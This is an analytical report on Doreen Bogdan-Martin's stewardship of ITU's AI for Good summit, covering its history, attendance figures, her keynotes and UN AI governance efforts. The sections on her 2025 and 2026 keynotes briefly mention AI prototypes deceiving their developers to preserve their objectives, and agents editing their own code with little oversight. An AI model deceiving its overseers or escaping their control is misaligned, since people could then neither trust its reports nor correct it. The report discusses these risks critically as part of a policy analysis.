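# Doreen Bogdan-Martin and the AI for Good Global Summit since 2023

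## What is the AI for Good summit, and how did Bogdan-Martin come to lead it?

The AI for Good Global Summit is an annual meeting in Geneva on uses of artificial intelligence in health, farming, education, disaster relief and other fields of public benefit. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, runs it as the main event of a year-round programme of the same name. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American who has spent most of her career at ITU, became the agency's Secretary-General on 1 January 2023 and has hosted every summit since that July. She took over the event from her predecessor, Houlin Zhao, who held the first one in 2017. Much of what visitors see at the summit today dates from his tenure.

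ITU was founded in 1865 to coordinate telegraph lines. It now coordinates the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits so that one country's transmitters do not interfere with another's. It also sets technical standards that let networks and devices work together, and it helps poorer countries build networks. Its members are 194 states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations.

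ITU links AI to its own work through the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals, divided into 169 targets, that UN members adopted in 2015 for 2030. They include ending poverty and hunger, reducing inequality and tackling climate change. In its *AI for Good Global Summit Report* (2017), ITU argued that AI could speed up work on the goals but needs huge amounts of data. Countries can get that data only by digitising on a large scale, which requires affordable broadband, and broadband is ITU's business. The argument is a little convenient for ITU, but it explains why a telecommunications agency saw AI as part of its work.

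### From a prize competition to a summit

AI for Good's *About us* traces the summit to ITU's collaboration with the XPRIZE Foundation, an American non-profit that offers large cash prizes for technical breakthroughs. XPRIZE was running the IBM Watson AI XPRIZE, a $5 million contest for AI systems that address major social problems, when it signed a partnership agreement with ITU in 2016. According to XPRIZE, ITU would propose judges, help find datasets and test environments, and offer mentors to the contestants.

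The two organisations held the first summit at ITU's headquarters from 7 to 9 June 2017, in partnership with twenty UN agencies. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, sent a video address, and leading AI researchers attended, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Fei-Fei Li. After the plenary talks, participants split into sixteen "breakthrough groups" on subjects such as hunger, privacy and the future of work, and a rapporteur from each group presented its proposals to the full meeting. Robert Kirkpatrick of Global Pulse, the UN's data initiative, suggested a global fund to pay for AI research and open-source tools aimed at the SDGs.

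Zhao wanted the second summit, in May 2018, to be more practical. According to ITU's *Near-term opportunities to apply artificial intelligence for ‘good’ focus of Global Summit* (2018), teams spent a day presenting possible projects, which the organisers saw as matchmaking between people with problems and people with solutions. On the last day, participants judged whether the proposals were feasible, could grow, and addressed a truly global problem. AI for Good still describes the summit as a place where AI innovators meet "problem owners".

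The programme moved online in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and AI for Good says it held hundreds of virtual sessions in that period. In 2022 it launched the Neural Network, a free website where members can watch past sessions and find one another. By the time Bogdan-Martin took over, the summit had its name, its basic format, many UN partners and an online audience.

### Bogdan-Martin's route to the post

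Bogdan-Martin was already at ITU when the summit began in 2017, but her role did not put her in charge of it. Her CV, which the United States submitted with her nomination in ITU's *Candidacy for the Post of Secretary-General* (2025), starts with four years as a telecommunications specialist at the US Department of Commerce. She moved to ITU's development bureau on secondment in 1993 and spent the next fifteen years there, working mostly on the regulation of telecoms markets. From 2008 to 2018 she ran the department for strategic planning and membership, which had about 80 staff. Her duties included ITU's communications and major conferences, so she probably had some involvement in the 2017 summit. But she claims credit for AI for Good only from 2023 onwards, and the programme for the first event, ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), does not list her as a speaker.

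Her first elected post came in 2018, when member states chose her as director of the development bureau. She won narrowly, with 95 votes when she needed 89, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *UN International Telecommunication Union Re-elects Leadership Another Four Years* (2018). Four years later, at the Plenipotentiary Conference in Bucharest, she stood for Secretary-General against Rashid Ismailov of Russia. She won by 139 votes to 25 (ITU, 2022) and became the first woman to lead the agency.

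Bogdan-Martin had campaigned on internet access. ITU's (2022) announcement of her election quoted her on climate, gender inequality and the 2.7 billion people then offline, but did not mention AI. Generative AI reached a mass public in the months around the start of her term, and the AI for Good summit, previously a sideline for the telecoms agency, became one of its most visible activities. Her official biography, in ITU's *Office of the Secretary-General*, now lists a fair share in the benefits of AI among her priorities.

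Member states re-elected her in Doha on 12 November 2026. Gulf Times' *ITU Secretary-General reelected for second term* (2026) reported that she won 164 of 173 votes, with 83 needed, and Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed* noted that she had no challengers. The other nine ballots were almost certainly blank or invalid, because ITU excludes such ballots when it calculates the majority, and 83 is exactly the majority of 164. Since she was the only candidate, a state that objected to her could show it only by casting a blank or invalid ballot.

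The vote reflected very broad support for Bogdan-Martin, including from two very different American governments. President Biden backed her in 2022, and Marco Rubio, as Secretary of State, signed the nomination letter for 2026. Not every incumbent in Doha was re-elected. Fiona Alexander, a former US official who worked on internet governance, describes in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (Alexander, 2026) how Nele Leosk of Estonia unseated the sitting director of the development bureau. Alexander emphasizes the billions of dollars in connectivity pledges that Bogdan-Martin gathered and her repairs to ITU's finances, so the vote was hardly a referendum on the summit. ITU's candidacy document lists AI for Good among many successes and claims that she made it "the world's leading platform" of its kind, though this is a candidate's description of her own work.

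Her second term runs from January 2027 to the end of 2030, which is also the deadline for the SDGs. ITU's rules allow two terms in any one post, so it will be her last as Secretary-General.

### What the Secretary-General can and cannot decide

The Secretary-General has less power than the title suggests. Under ITU's constitution, the supreme body is the Plenipotentiary Conference, where every member state has one vote. It meets every four years to set general policy, adopt the strategic plan, fix budget limits and elect the leadership. Between conferences, a Council, currently made up of 48 member states, governs on its behalf and controls the finances. The Secretary-General directs the central secretariat, coordinates the agency's work and acts as its legal representative. She answers to the Council for administration and finances.

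Bogdan-Martin can give the summit direction, speak for it and bring in presidents and chief executives. She cannot expand ITU's mandate on her own, and her announcements at the summit do not bind governments or companies. The programme works under Resolution 214, which the Bucharest conference that elected her also adopted.

Bogdan-Martin is the summit's host and public face, but a good deal of the daily work happens in a bureau led by another elected official. ITU has five elected leaders, where other UN agencies have one, and the member states, not Bogdan-Martin, choose the heads of its three technical bureaus. Going by the biographies on AI for Good's website, much of the AI for Good staff works in the standardisation bureau, whose elected director is Seizo Onoe of Japan.

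### The UN partners

Twenty UN agencies took part in 2017, and ITU counted 32 a year later. ITU advertised "over 40" for the 2023 and 2024 summits, and the number reached 53 in 2025, according to AI for Good's slides for the 2026 summit. At least 20 of the 33 agencies added between 2017 and 2025 had joined by Bogdan-Martin's first summit in 2023.

The number of UN partners has little room left to grow. The same slides describe a UN-wide portal of AI projects that covers 55 UN entities. If that is roughly the number of UN bodies with any AI activity to report, nearly all of them are already partners of the summit, and the partner count is no longer much of a guide to how committed any one of them is.

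The partners' role in 2017 is fairly well documented, because the programme lists the leader of most working groups. Several UN agencies led sessions in their own fields: the World Health Organization (WHO) on health, the World Food Programme and the International Fund for Agricultural Development on hunger, UNICEF on disaster relief, and the International Labour Organization, with two other UN bodies, on the future of work.

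Some partnerships have since turned into longer projects. WHO and the World Intellectual Property Organization work with ITU on AI for health. The UN's weather and environment agencies joined ITU in a group on natural disasters, the Food and Agriculture Organization in one on digital farming, and the UN's economic commission for Europe in an initiative on road safety. UNESCO and ITU lead a UN working group on AI, and the United Nations University helped produce a report. These eight UN bodies have a named task in AI for Good's history or slides. The roles of the other forty or so partners could range from running a workshop to lending a logo.

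The phrase "about 40 UN agencies" still turns up in publicity for the event, well after the count passed 50. The likeliest reason is dull. Organisers, sponsors and speakers copy a standard paragraph from one year to the next, and "over 40" remains true at 53, so nobody has to correct it. Someone then shortens "over" to "about", and the sentence is wrong. Other numbers lag in the same way: the current version of AI for Good's *About us* gives a community of 37,000 active contributors, while the slides for 2026 give the Neural Network more than 55,000 members. (The two may not measure quite the same thing.)

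### How the event runs

ITU organises the summit, and the Swiss government is its "co-convener". Switzerland did not have that role at the start. XPRIZE co-organised the summit in 2017, and the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society for computer scientists, joined as a partner in 2018. Neither appears in AI for Good's standard description today, where Switzerland is the only non-UN body named alongside ITU. The title makes the host country a joint sponsor of the invitation but gives it no formal authority over ITU, which answers to all its members.

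The summit has had sponsors since it began in 2017, when they paid for the coffee breaks and social events. In 2018 the gold sponsors were the Association for Computing Machinery, the Kay Family Foundation, the accountancy firm PwC and the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia, and the silver sponsors were Ernst & Young and the Zero Abuse Project. By 2026 there was a diamond tier above gold, along with separate categories for companies that back networking events or single sessions. Countries can also take a pavilion, and the early list for 2026 included Japan, Malawi, the United States and China. ITU openly offers sponsors visibility in return, and its partnerships manager invites firms with suitable products to "be seen supporting the leading UN platform" and to show their work to the audience.

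Around the stage there are several programmes that run all year and come to a head in Geneva:

- The Innovation Factory is a competition and support scheme for start-ups. It has held more than 60 pitching contests and received over 1,000 applications, and it has picked about one applicant in five to pitch.
- The Robotics for Good Youth Challenge is for school-age teams. AI for Good counts more than 7,500 participants in over 1,200 teams, 40% of them girls.
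- The AI Skills Coalition offers free AI courses from a range of providers.

The Skills Coalition is the clearest example of something Bogdan-Martin added, since it launched during her term and she lists it among her achievements. The musician will.i.am is its goodwill ambassador, and it announced three new partners at the 2026 summit. The AI for Good Global Commission also held its first meeting at that summit. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, lead the commission, with Bogdan-Martin as vice-chair. Governance sessions have also taken up a growing share of the programme.

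### How many people come

Attendance figures for the summit are uncertain, and the organisers' own numbers differ even for the first one. ITU's 2017 report gives a figure of more than 500 people on site, while AI for Good's later history gives "over 400".

The recent totals are far larger. For 2025, AI for Good reports more than 11,000 participants from at least 169 countries, with 280 sessions and over 800 speakers. The slide lists all the participants under the summit's name, but they include people who came for the meeting of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) in the same week. WSIS is a UN process on digital development that is older than AI for Good and has its own following among governments and civil society.

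ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) explicitly combines attendance at the two events, giving a total of over 12,000 people from 177 countries. Neither year's figure shows how many people came for AI for Good alone. The summit has plainly outgrown the few hundred people of 2017, but the 12,000 can't be compared directly with the 500 of that year because it covers two events.

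Online attendance is also hard to compare. The first summit drew 5,000 webcast connections and the 2025 summit drew more than 10,000 people online, but one person can open several connections, so these figures don't show that attendance doubled.

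## What has she argued in her opening keynotes?

Bogdan-Martin has given a keynote at the opening of every summit since 2023. In all four speeches, she argues that AI could do a great deal for the poorest countries, but only if people deliberately make that happen, so her audience needs to act. She names a different main danger each year and gradually shifts the responsibility for dealing with it from governments to individuals.

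### 2023: three futures for 2030

She gave her first keynote on 6 July 2023, about seven months after the release of ChatGPT. In the text ITU published, she starts by saying that only 12% of the SDG targets are on track. She then asks the audience to picture the UN General Assembly on 25 September 2030, fifteen years to the day after governments adopted the goals, and describes three ways things might have gone by then.

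In her optimistic scenario, countries have met to declare victory. AI has helped find cures for cancer and Alzheimer's, raise crop yields and cut the use of fossil fuels, and poverty and inequality have fallen. In the second scenario, unchecked AI threatens millions of jobs and spreads disinformation, causing social unrest and instability between states. In the third, AI brings breakthroughs in medicine, energy and education, but wealthy countries keep the gains and power becomes far more concentrated.

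She argues that politics will decide which of the three outcomes happens. AI goes unchecked if countries can't agree on regulation. The rich get the gains if the guardrails are too weak or leave out poorer countries, while everyone ignores the digital divide. AI rescues the SDGs if governments move fast and adopt global frameworks that contain the risks and leave room for innovation.

This argument is incomplete. Guardrails could plausibly prevent some of the harms in the unchecked scenario, and better internet access would help to spread the gains. But she doesn't explain in the speech how a global framework would lead to new drugs or power plants. She also leaves out the possibility that governments regulate AI well and share it widely, but it still does only a little for the SDGs because hunger and poverty depend so much on war, debt and bad government.

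She asked the audience to use the summit to make concrete proposals for regulation. She wanted AI that doesn't discriminate, data that works for people, and support for countries with little technology of their own. She also listed unanswered questions, including whether to pause "giant AI experiments", a phrase from a well-known open letter of that March. She largely answered that question a few lines later by saying that AI development would not wait.

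### 2024: the AI Generation

By the next summit, governments had started to write rules, and the keynote was more optimistic. Bogdan-Martin (2024), in *AI for Good Global Summit 2024*, told the audience to look left and right and imagine that one of them had never sent an email. This was true of a third of humanity, 2.6 billion people, whom she described as shut out of the AI revolution and without a voice. Her slogan, "We are the AI Generation", meant that people alive today are responsible for making the technology safe and inclusive.

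She saw common principles emerging from the various national and regional rules, but worried that they would fragment and that many countries had no part in them. She then compared AI to a genie out of its bottle and organised the rest of the speech around three wishes it should grant.

Her own first wish was to scale up AI projects that serve the SDGs, and she claimed that AI can speed up progress on 70% of the targets. She also wished for inclusive innovation and gave two start-ups from the summit's competition as examples. Bioniks, from Pakistan, fitted a bionic arm to Muhammed, a four-year-old boy, who then asked for a shirt that he could button himself. Ultrasound AI, a women-led American company, predicts premature births and had worked with expectant mothers in Ghana. Both examples show that the products are useful, but they are weaker evidence of inclusion, since a start-up can help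 a patient in Ghana without anyone there having a say in how the system works.

The last wish was for AI that is safe, secure and trustworthy. In 2024, a record year for elections, that mostly meant addressing deepfakes. She talked about disinformation, young people's mental health and cybersecurity, and proposed watermarks and other standards for verifying content as the remedy. She said generative AI had brought the world a step closer to human-level AI, but drew no conclusion about safety from this.

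### 2025: the rush to embed AI everywhere

Bogdan-Martin made her most definite claim about risk in her keynote of 8 July 2025. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *We are the AI Generation* (2025), she began by describing how AI had advanced in a year from generating text to agents that could book and pay for a holiday. She acknowledged fears about jobs, the environment and human survival, then argued that "the biggest risk we face isn't AI eliminating the human race" but the race to embed AI everywhere before anyone understands what that means for people and the planet.

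Her examples were people mistaking the fluent output of a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) for real meaning, coming to depend on it emotionally or in their work, and handing important decisions to systems that only seem human.

Her next example fits poorly with the ranking. Advanced prototypes, she said, had learned to deceive their own developers in tests to preserve their objectives, and she called this a chilling reminder of what is at stake with systems that people can't fully control. She didn't name the experiments or say how often the deception occurred. She then said the risk that keeps her up at night is leaving the most vulnerable further behind, so a listener could reasonably have been unsure which of the three risks worried her most.

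Her story about farmers in West Africa best illustrates her main point. They had an app meant to diagnose sick livestock from photographs, but its developers had trained it on foreign breeds, so it kept misdiagnosing animals and the farmers gave up on it. She named neither the app nor the country, so the story can't be checked, though this kind of failure is common in image recognition. She used it to argue for governance that makes AI reflect local needs. It seems to me that the story more easily supports using local data and testing before release. A government could require both, but a competent developer would do them anyway, and the farmers protected themselves without any policy.

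She asked for skills, inclusive governance and technical standards, with skills first. Students and teachers should learn to tell fluency from truth. Ordinary users can't change a model's weights, the numbers set during training, but they can check facts, write better prompts and demand transparency. This is sensible advice for someone using a chatbot, but it helps much less when a bank uses AI to turn down a loan, because the applicant may never see the output they are supposed to question.

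### 2026: agents and agency

Bogdan-Martin (2026) built her speech, *AI for Good Global Summit 2026*, around two senses of the word "agency". She observed that everyone was now talking about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps on a person's behalf. "Agency" comes from the Latin for setting something in motion, and AI systems increasingly have it in that sense. But she argued that agency in the fuller sense includes judgement and moral responsibility, which belong to people, so humans have the power to decide whether, when and how AI acts for them.

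She was blunter than before about AI's downsides. She said that its electricity use was on course to more than double by 2030, and that rich countries were adopting it over twice as fast as poor ones. She also said that AI agent traffic had overtaken human activity on the internet, but gave no figure or source.

For her main example, Bogdan-Martin asked the audience to imagine two pregnant women who consult a chatbot about swollen legs. The one who writes in English would probably get a warning about pre-eclampsia, a complication that kills more than 70,000 mothers a year. The one who writes in Kiswahili might be told not to worry, because AI systems often do worse in languages with less training data. That general weakness is real, but she cited no test in which a chatbot gave the bad answer.

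The solution Bogdan-Martin offered only partly fits the problem. Israel Adegoke, an engineer in Lagos, built a speech recognition system for Kiswahili that runs offline on cheap devices, and his model for health questionnaires won a competition that ITU ran with Zindi. Speech recognition would help the second woman ask her question, but whether she gets the right answer depends on the system that replies.

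She told the audience to use their "AI agency" for good. They could do this by learning new skills, working on a security standard (ITU wants AI agents to have verifiable identities) or enacting a policy. She quoted Pope Leo XIV on builders choosing carefully how to build, and said that everyone has AI agency, whether or not they have access to a frontier model.

The weak point in her argument is the claim that technology has agency only if humans decide to give it, because people have very unequal influence over that decision. A handful of companies decide how much autonomy the most capable systems get, and a teacher in Nairobi who takes an AI course has no say in it. But Bogdan-Martin has no power over the companies either, and she was asking an audience of engineers, officials and students to do what was within their reach.

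### How the message moved

| Year | Main danger | SDGs mentioned by name | Who must act | What she asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI without adequate rules, or with gains only for the rich | 8 times | Governments, advised by experts | Global guardrails |
| 2024 | A third of humanity left out | 5 times | Governments, the UN, standards bodies | More projects, support for start-ups, common standards |
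| 2025 | AI embedded everywhere without understanding | Never | Everyone from teachers to policymakers | Skills, inclusive governance, standards |
| 2026 | People giving up their judgement to AI agents | Never | Each person, especially builders | Use of their own "AI agency" |

Bogdan-Martin's recent keynotes don't name the SDGs, even though they are the summit's official purpose. In 2023 she measured all three futures against them. In 2025 she referred only to "global goals", and in 2026 she spoke of hunger, disease and a warming planet without tying them to the goals. She has not explained the change. She may have dropped the SDGs partly out of tact, since the US government told the UN General Assembly in March 2025 that it rejected them, and she needed its nomination to run again. Targets so far off track may also have stopped being a good way to rally support.

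I think the move from governments to individuals matters more. In the 2023 speech, the outcome depends on whether states can agree on rules. By 2026 it seems to depend on whether each listener makes good choices, which is more encouraging to an audience but a weaker account of how AI gets controlled. The shift is partly excusable because governments had just spent two days on the subject at the UN's own dialogue on AI governance, which had finished in the same building the day before.

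She gave a more conventional summary in an interview with GZERO Media (2026) two days after the 2026 keynote. She said that both the warnings about AI and the opportunities are real, and that "it's time to move from principles to practice". The same idea was already in the subtitle of the summit's 2024 governance day, "From Principles to Implementation".

### Her view on losing control of AI

In 2023 Bogdan-Martin asked whether humans would control AI more than it controls them, and whether it would help humanity or destroy it. She said neither question had an answer yet. But none of her three scenarios for 2030 had AI controlling or destroying humanity. The worst ended in unrest and economic disparity.

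The 2025 speech looks like a retreat from that open question, although ranking one risk above another doesn't dismiss the lower one. The coverage made it look more like a retreat. Mishra (2025) quoted the line about the biggest risk in his UN News report, *UN summit confronts AI's dawn of wonders and warnings*, but left out the deceptive prototypes. Bogdan-Martin gave no reason for ranking careless deployment above extinction. She may have meant that it is more likely, or more urgent because it is already happening. Both claims are defensible, but neither shows that careless deployment is the bigger risk. The size of the harm matters too, and even a small chance of human extinction is a very large risk.

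The two dangers also overlap, and her best evidence in 2025 was for the one she had ranked lower. If companies rush agents into banks and hospitals before understanding them, and some of those agents have learned to deceive their developers, careless deployment is one way people could lose control.

In 2026, Bogdan-Martin discussed the loss of human control over AI in more depth than in any earlier keynote. She said that AI agents might soon edit their own code and build other agents with little or no human oversight, and that "some warn" the next AI system could be the last that humans are able to control. She neither endorsed nor disputed the warning. She replied that people should shape AI and not fear it. This assumes they will still be able to shape it, which the people giving the warning doubt. Two days earlier, she had not raised loss of control in her remarks to governments at the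 opening of the UN dialogue (Bogdan-Martin, 2026, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

This looks like a change of emphasis. She doesn't say in any of the four speeches how likely she thinks a catastrophe is, so they contain no stated view that could have changed. Her requests are a better guide to what she thinks. Someone who had come to see loss of control as a leading danger would probably ask for limits on the most capable systems, or at least for independent tests before their release. She has asked for guardrails only in general terms, and for inclusion, skills and standards, which ITU can help provide and its members broadly support. The GZERO interview doesn't change this reading, because the warnings she called "real" there were, by GZERO's account, about jobs, unequal access, trust, security and governance.

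### How well do her figures on the divide hold up?

Much of Bogdan-Martin's argument that AI is leaving poorer countries behind rests on three statistics. All three have real sources but need careful interpretation.

**People offline.** Bogdan-Martin put the number of people offline at 2.7 billion in 2023, 2.6 billion in 2024 and 2025, and 2.2 billion in 2026. Most of the 400 million drop in the last year is a statistical revision. When ITU (2025) published the figure of 2.2 billion, it also cut its estimate for 2024 from 2.6 to 2.3 billion, so the like-for-like fall was about 100 million. IT-Online reported a year earlier that ITU had raised its figure for 2023 to 2.8 billion, above the one in her 2023 keynote. The number of people offline is clearly falling, but her keynotes don't reliably show how fast. She also overstated the 2025 figure slightly by saying that these people had "never,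 ever connected". The estimate covers people who don't use the internet now, some of whom may have used it before.

**Countries with AI computing power.** In 2025 she said that researchers had mapped the world's AI data centres and found computing power in only 32 countries, with more than 150 going without. The researchers, a team at the University of Oxford, checked the customer websites of nine large cloud providers to see where they offer AI computing, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) estimate in *AI Compute Sovereignty* that the nine have about 70% of the world market. The method misses smaller providers and was not meant to count machines owned by universities or governments, so a country off the list may still have some computing power.

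In other respects the figure overstates how widely AI computing is spread. Deloitte quotes the Oxford institute as finding 34 countries with public AI computing, only 24 of which have the kind needed to train models. (ITPro's report on the study gives 33, so the exact count depends on the version.) A data centre in one country also often belongs to a company from another. The Decoder counts 87 AI hubs run by American companies, 39 by Chinese ones and six by European ones. Hawkins and colleagues treat location, ownership and the origin of the chips separately, and the figure of 32 covers only location. Bogdan-Martin's broad point still holds, and if anything control over AI computing is more concentrated than her number suggests.

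**Countries without an AI policy.** The 85% figure is the least reliable of the three. In September 2023, Bogdan-Martin wrote to ITU's member states to ask about their AI policies and regulations (*Artificial Intelligence Landscape Survey*, 2023). By the following May, 69 had replied, 57 of them developing countries, according to ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2024). So 85% means about 59 countries. ITU had 193 members at the time, and the survey has no data on the other 124. The true share without a policy could be anywhere from 31%, if all 124 had one, to 95%, if none did.

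What the number measures has also changed. ITU's *AI Governance Day* records her telling delegates at the 2024 governance day that 85% of the states that replied had no "regulations or policies", while her foreword to the same report mentions only regulations. In the 2025 keynote, the wording became "no AI policy or strategy". These measures differ, since a country can have a strategy but no regulation.

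She correctly said "respondents" in that keynote, but she and Mishra later left the word out. Mishra wrote that 85% of countries lacked a policy or strategy, and Bogdan-Martin said in GZERO Media's *AI for Good depends on global cooperation, says ITU's Doreen Bogdan-Martin* that "85% don't have an AI strategy". By then the survey was nearly two years old, and governments had been writing AI policies in the meantime.

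ITU has tried to replace the figure. Bogdan-Martin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Landscape Survey 2025*, asked member states for new answers by 10 January 2026, partly to inform that year's summit. ITU was still analysing the replies at the end of March, according to its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). In her July keynote, she cited neither the old percentage nor a new one.

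## How did governance become part of the summit?

Governance became part of the summit because ITU can bring governments together, and by 2024 many of them wanted somewhere to discuss how to regulate AI. ITU's member states have never asked it to write rules for AI. The summit ran its own governance sessions for two years, and in 2026 the UN held a separate meeting alongside it.

### What ITU's members asked for

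ITU's mandate on AI comes from Resolution 214, which the Bucharest conference adopted in the autumn of 2022, weeks before the release of ChatGPT. The resolution, ITU's *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), ties nearly all of ITU's work on AI to telecoms. ITU is to study how AI can make networks more efficient and help build the networks that AI depends on. The Secretary-General is to work with other UN agencies on uses of AI for development, for instance through AI for Good, share advice with developing countries, and report to the Council every year.

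The text does not contain the words governance, regulation, safety or ethics. It mentions standards once, in a list of things other organisations were already doing.

The digital rights group Global Partners Digital predicted in *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary* (2022) that the resolution would lead to new guidance documents and toolkits but not change ITU's mandate. It warned, however, that some members might later try to expand the agency's AI work, including into technical standards. Within two years some did, Western governments among them. Australia, Canada and the United States (2024) proposed a resolution on AI standards to complement Resolution 214, and ITU's standardisation assembly in New Delhi adopted one that year.

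Resolution 214 does not stop ITU from hosting a discussion of AI rules. Its clauses on AI for Good and on sharing advice give ITU some justification for hosting one, but they justify little more than that.

### The summit's own sessions

The summit held its first AI Governance Day on 29 May 2024. Six weeks earlier, Bogdan-Martin told journalists in *AI for Good Virtual Media Roundtable* (2024) that the most visible change since the previous summit was how fast governments had responded to AI. She mentioned the EU's AI Act, the G7's Hiroshima process and a UN General Assembly resolution from that March. ITU and UNESCO had also led a UN white paper that identified about 50 existing UN instruments relevant to AI governance. The day's discussions were meant to move from principles to implementation, and Bogdan-Martin already thought technical standards were the way to do it. They resulted in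 a non-binding report.

ITU renamed the event the AI Governance Dialogue for 10 July 2025. In her foreword to the report that followed, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, Bogdan-Martin (2025) counts it as the second in an annual series. The co-chairs were Majed Al Mesmar, head of the United Arab Emirates' telecoms regulator, and Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI. Al Mesmar and Bouverot (2025) say in the *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* that ministers and senior officials joined more than ten thousand stakeholders from around 170 countries. That figure must be the attendance for the whole week, including WSIS.

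The co-chairs condensed the discussion into ten "pillars" for AI governance, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) offered as material for the UN's dialogue the following year. A co-chairs' summary is the two chairs' own account of a meeting. Governments don't negotiate or vote on the wording, so none of them has to follow it.

As an example of a result, Bogdan-Martin described a lunch on the day of her speech at which a government representative asked the others at his table for support, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Governance Dialogue* (2025). According to Digital Watch's summary, the request led to concrete offers of help, but she didn't say that in the speech.

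### Inclusion, capacity and standards

That speech is also her fullest account of what AI governance needs. She compared the UN's existing agreements, such as the Global Digital Compact of 2024, to a compass, which can point a ship in the right direction but can't move it. She argued that the world needs inclusion, capacity and standards to steer.

Bogdan-Martin argues for inclusion partly because countries can't be expected to apply safeguards that they had no role in designing and that don't suit local conditions. Capacity means computing power and data centres, but also officials who know enough to assess an AI system before they buy it. ITU has made a modest start on training them. In December 2025, it reported that participants from 31 countries had attended its first course on AI governance that October. Standards are supposed to turn high-level commitments into safeguards that engineers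 can build.

The three fit together well enough, because a government gains little from a place in negotiations if it has nobody qualified to take part. But the speech does not explain enforcement. A small country could have a voice, trained officials and excellent standards, and still have no way to make a foreign AI company comply.

She also said that more than 100 countries have no meaningful voice in global discussions of AI governance. She gave no source, but the figure most likely comes from the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. Its rapporteurs wrote in Philstar (2024) that 118 countries had not joined any AI governance framework. An article reposted on Longterm Wiki defines the number more narrowly, saying that 118 countries had joined none of the significant international initiatives of recent years, while seven, all developed, had joined every one.

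The figure of 118 counts countries that had joined none of these initiatives, and "no meaningful voice" is Bogdan-Martin's interpretation. Signing a declaration drafted by others may give a country very little say, and countries that have signed nothing can still speak and vote in the General Assembly. The count dates from 2024 at the latest, before the 2025 meetings in Paris and Kigali that she mentioned in the same passage. Still, 118 is about six in ten UN members, and her broader point that a few rich countries dominate these initiatives seems right.

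### The UN's separate dialogue

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, just before the summit. The General Assembly resolution that set up the Dialogue, which ITU quotes in its 2025 governance report, scheduled the first meeting alongside AI for Good and the next alongside a UN science and technology forum in New York.

The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, chaired the Dialogue, which is separate from the summit and does not belong to ITU. ITU and UNESCO coordinated its joint secretariat, as Bogdan-Martin said at the opening. The United Nations (2026) also lists the Secretary-General's executive office and the UN's office for digital technologies as members of the secretariat.

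Brookings describes the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance as the first international AI forum at which all 193 UN members sat at the same table. All 193 were entitled to take part, but Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* puts attendance at 2,200 people from over 100 countries, and Aneja and Gupta (2026) note in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the United States was absent. The mandate did not cover military uses of AI, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*.

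The meeting did bring in people whom earlier meetings had mostly left out. More than half of the written suggestions submitted beforehand came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group. A new 40-member scientific panel, led by Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its preliminary report. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported from Geneva, in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, that the panel warned that the evidence governments need to regulate AI could arrive too late to be useful.

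The written result was another co-chairs' summary. It covers human rights, child protection, gaps in access to AI, and developing countries' capacity to build and govern AI themselves, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The next meeting is due in May 2027.

None of this is binding. Aneja and Gupta argue that the UN lacks the legal authority to turn the Dialogue into enforceable commitments, and that many of the harms under discussion were already well documented. They want it to work towards mandatory disclosures and enforceable red lines for AI companies and governments. Stokel-Walker reported that Bogdan-Martin's deputy, Tomas Lamanauskas, said on a panel at the summit that binding global frameworks are essentially out of reach in the current political climate. In his view, that leaves national rules that have effects abroad and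 company policies that apply to users everywhere.

### How a standard makes a principle testable

If no treaty is coming, ITU can contribute mainly through standards. Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of its standardisation bureau, argued at the 2026 summit that standards are the most practical place for countries to start cooperating on AI governance.

Nobody can test a principle like "AI should be accountable" as it stands, because reasonable people can disagree about whether a system complies. A standard replaces the principle with a narrower requirement, a method for checking it and often a passing threshold. A laboratory can then run the check, a buyer can require the standard in a contract, and a government can write it into law. A company can ignore an ITU standard without penalty unless a contract or law requires it.

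In 2026 Bogdan-Martin called for AI agents to have identities that others can verify, an example of how a principle might become a standard that can be tested. The principle is that somebody should answer for what an agent does. If an agent contacts a hotel to book a room, the hotel therefore needs to know who operates it, whom it is acting for, and whether that person has allowed it to spend money. A standard could require the agent to carry a digital credential containing those facts, signed with a cryptographic key so that the hotel's computers can detect a forgery. The customer would also need a way to cancel the credential. A tester could then present the hotel's system with forged, expired and cancelled credentials and check that it rejects them all.

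A valid credential would let the hotel find out whom to hold responsible when something goes wrong, which is a real improvement on an anonymous agent. It would not make the agent honest or competent, and checking whether the agent is safe needs different tests.

The details above are only an illustration, because ITU has barely begun its work on agent identity. It launched a focus group on the subject at the July 2026 summit, with backing from Huawei, China Mobile, the French defence and technology company Thales, and the French and Korean governments. ITU focus groups do preparatory work, after which study groups draft the standards and members have to approve them.

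ITU has made more progress on testing AI models. In March 2025 it adopted a standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind most chatbots. A state-backed Chinese research academy is leading work to turn the standard into a working test system. Stokel-Walker points out that whoever writes the benchmarks decides what counts as safe or trustworthy. Chinese organisations have put much more effort into this than Western ones. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs ITU's study group on cybersecurity, complained at the summit that Western executives no longer know what ITU is.

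Drafting standards takes specialist engineers and years of meetings, so the countries with the least capacity will probably have the least influence over them too, which complicates Bogdan-Martin's argument about inclusion.

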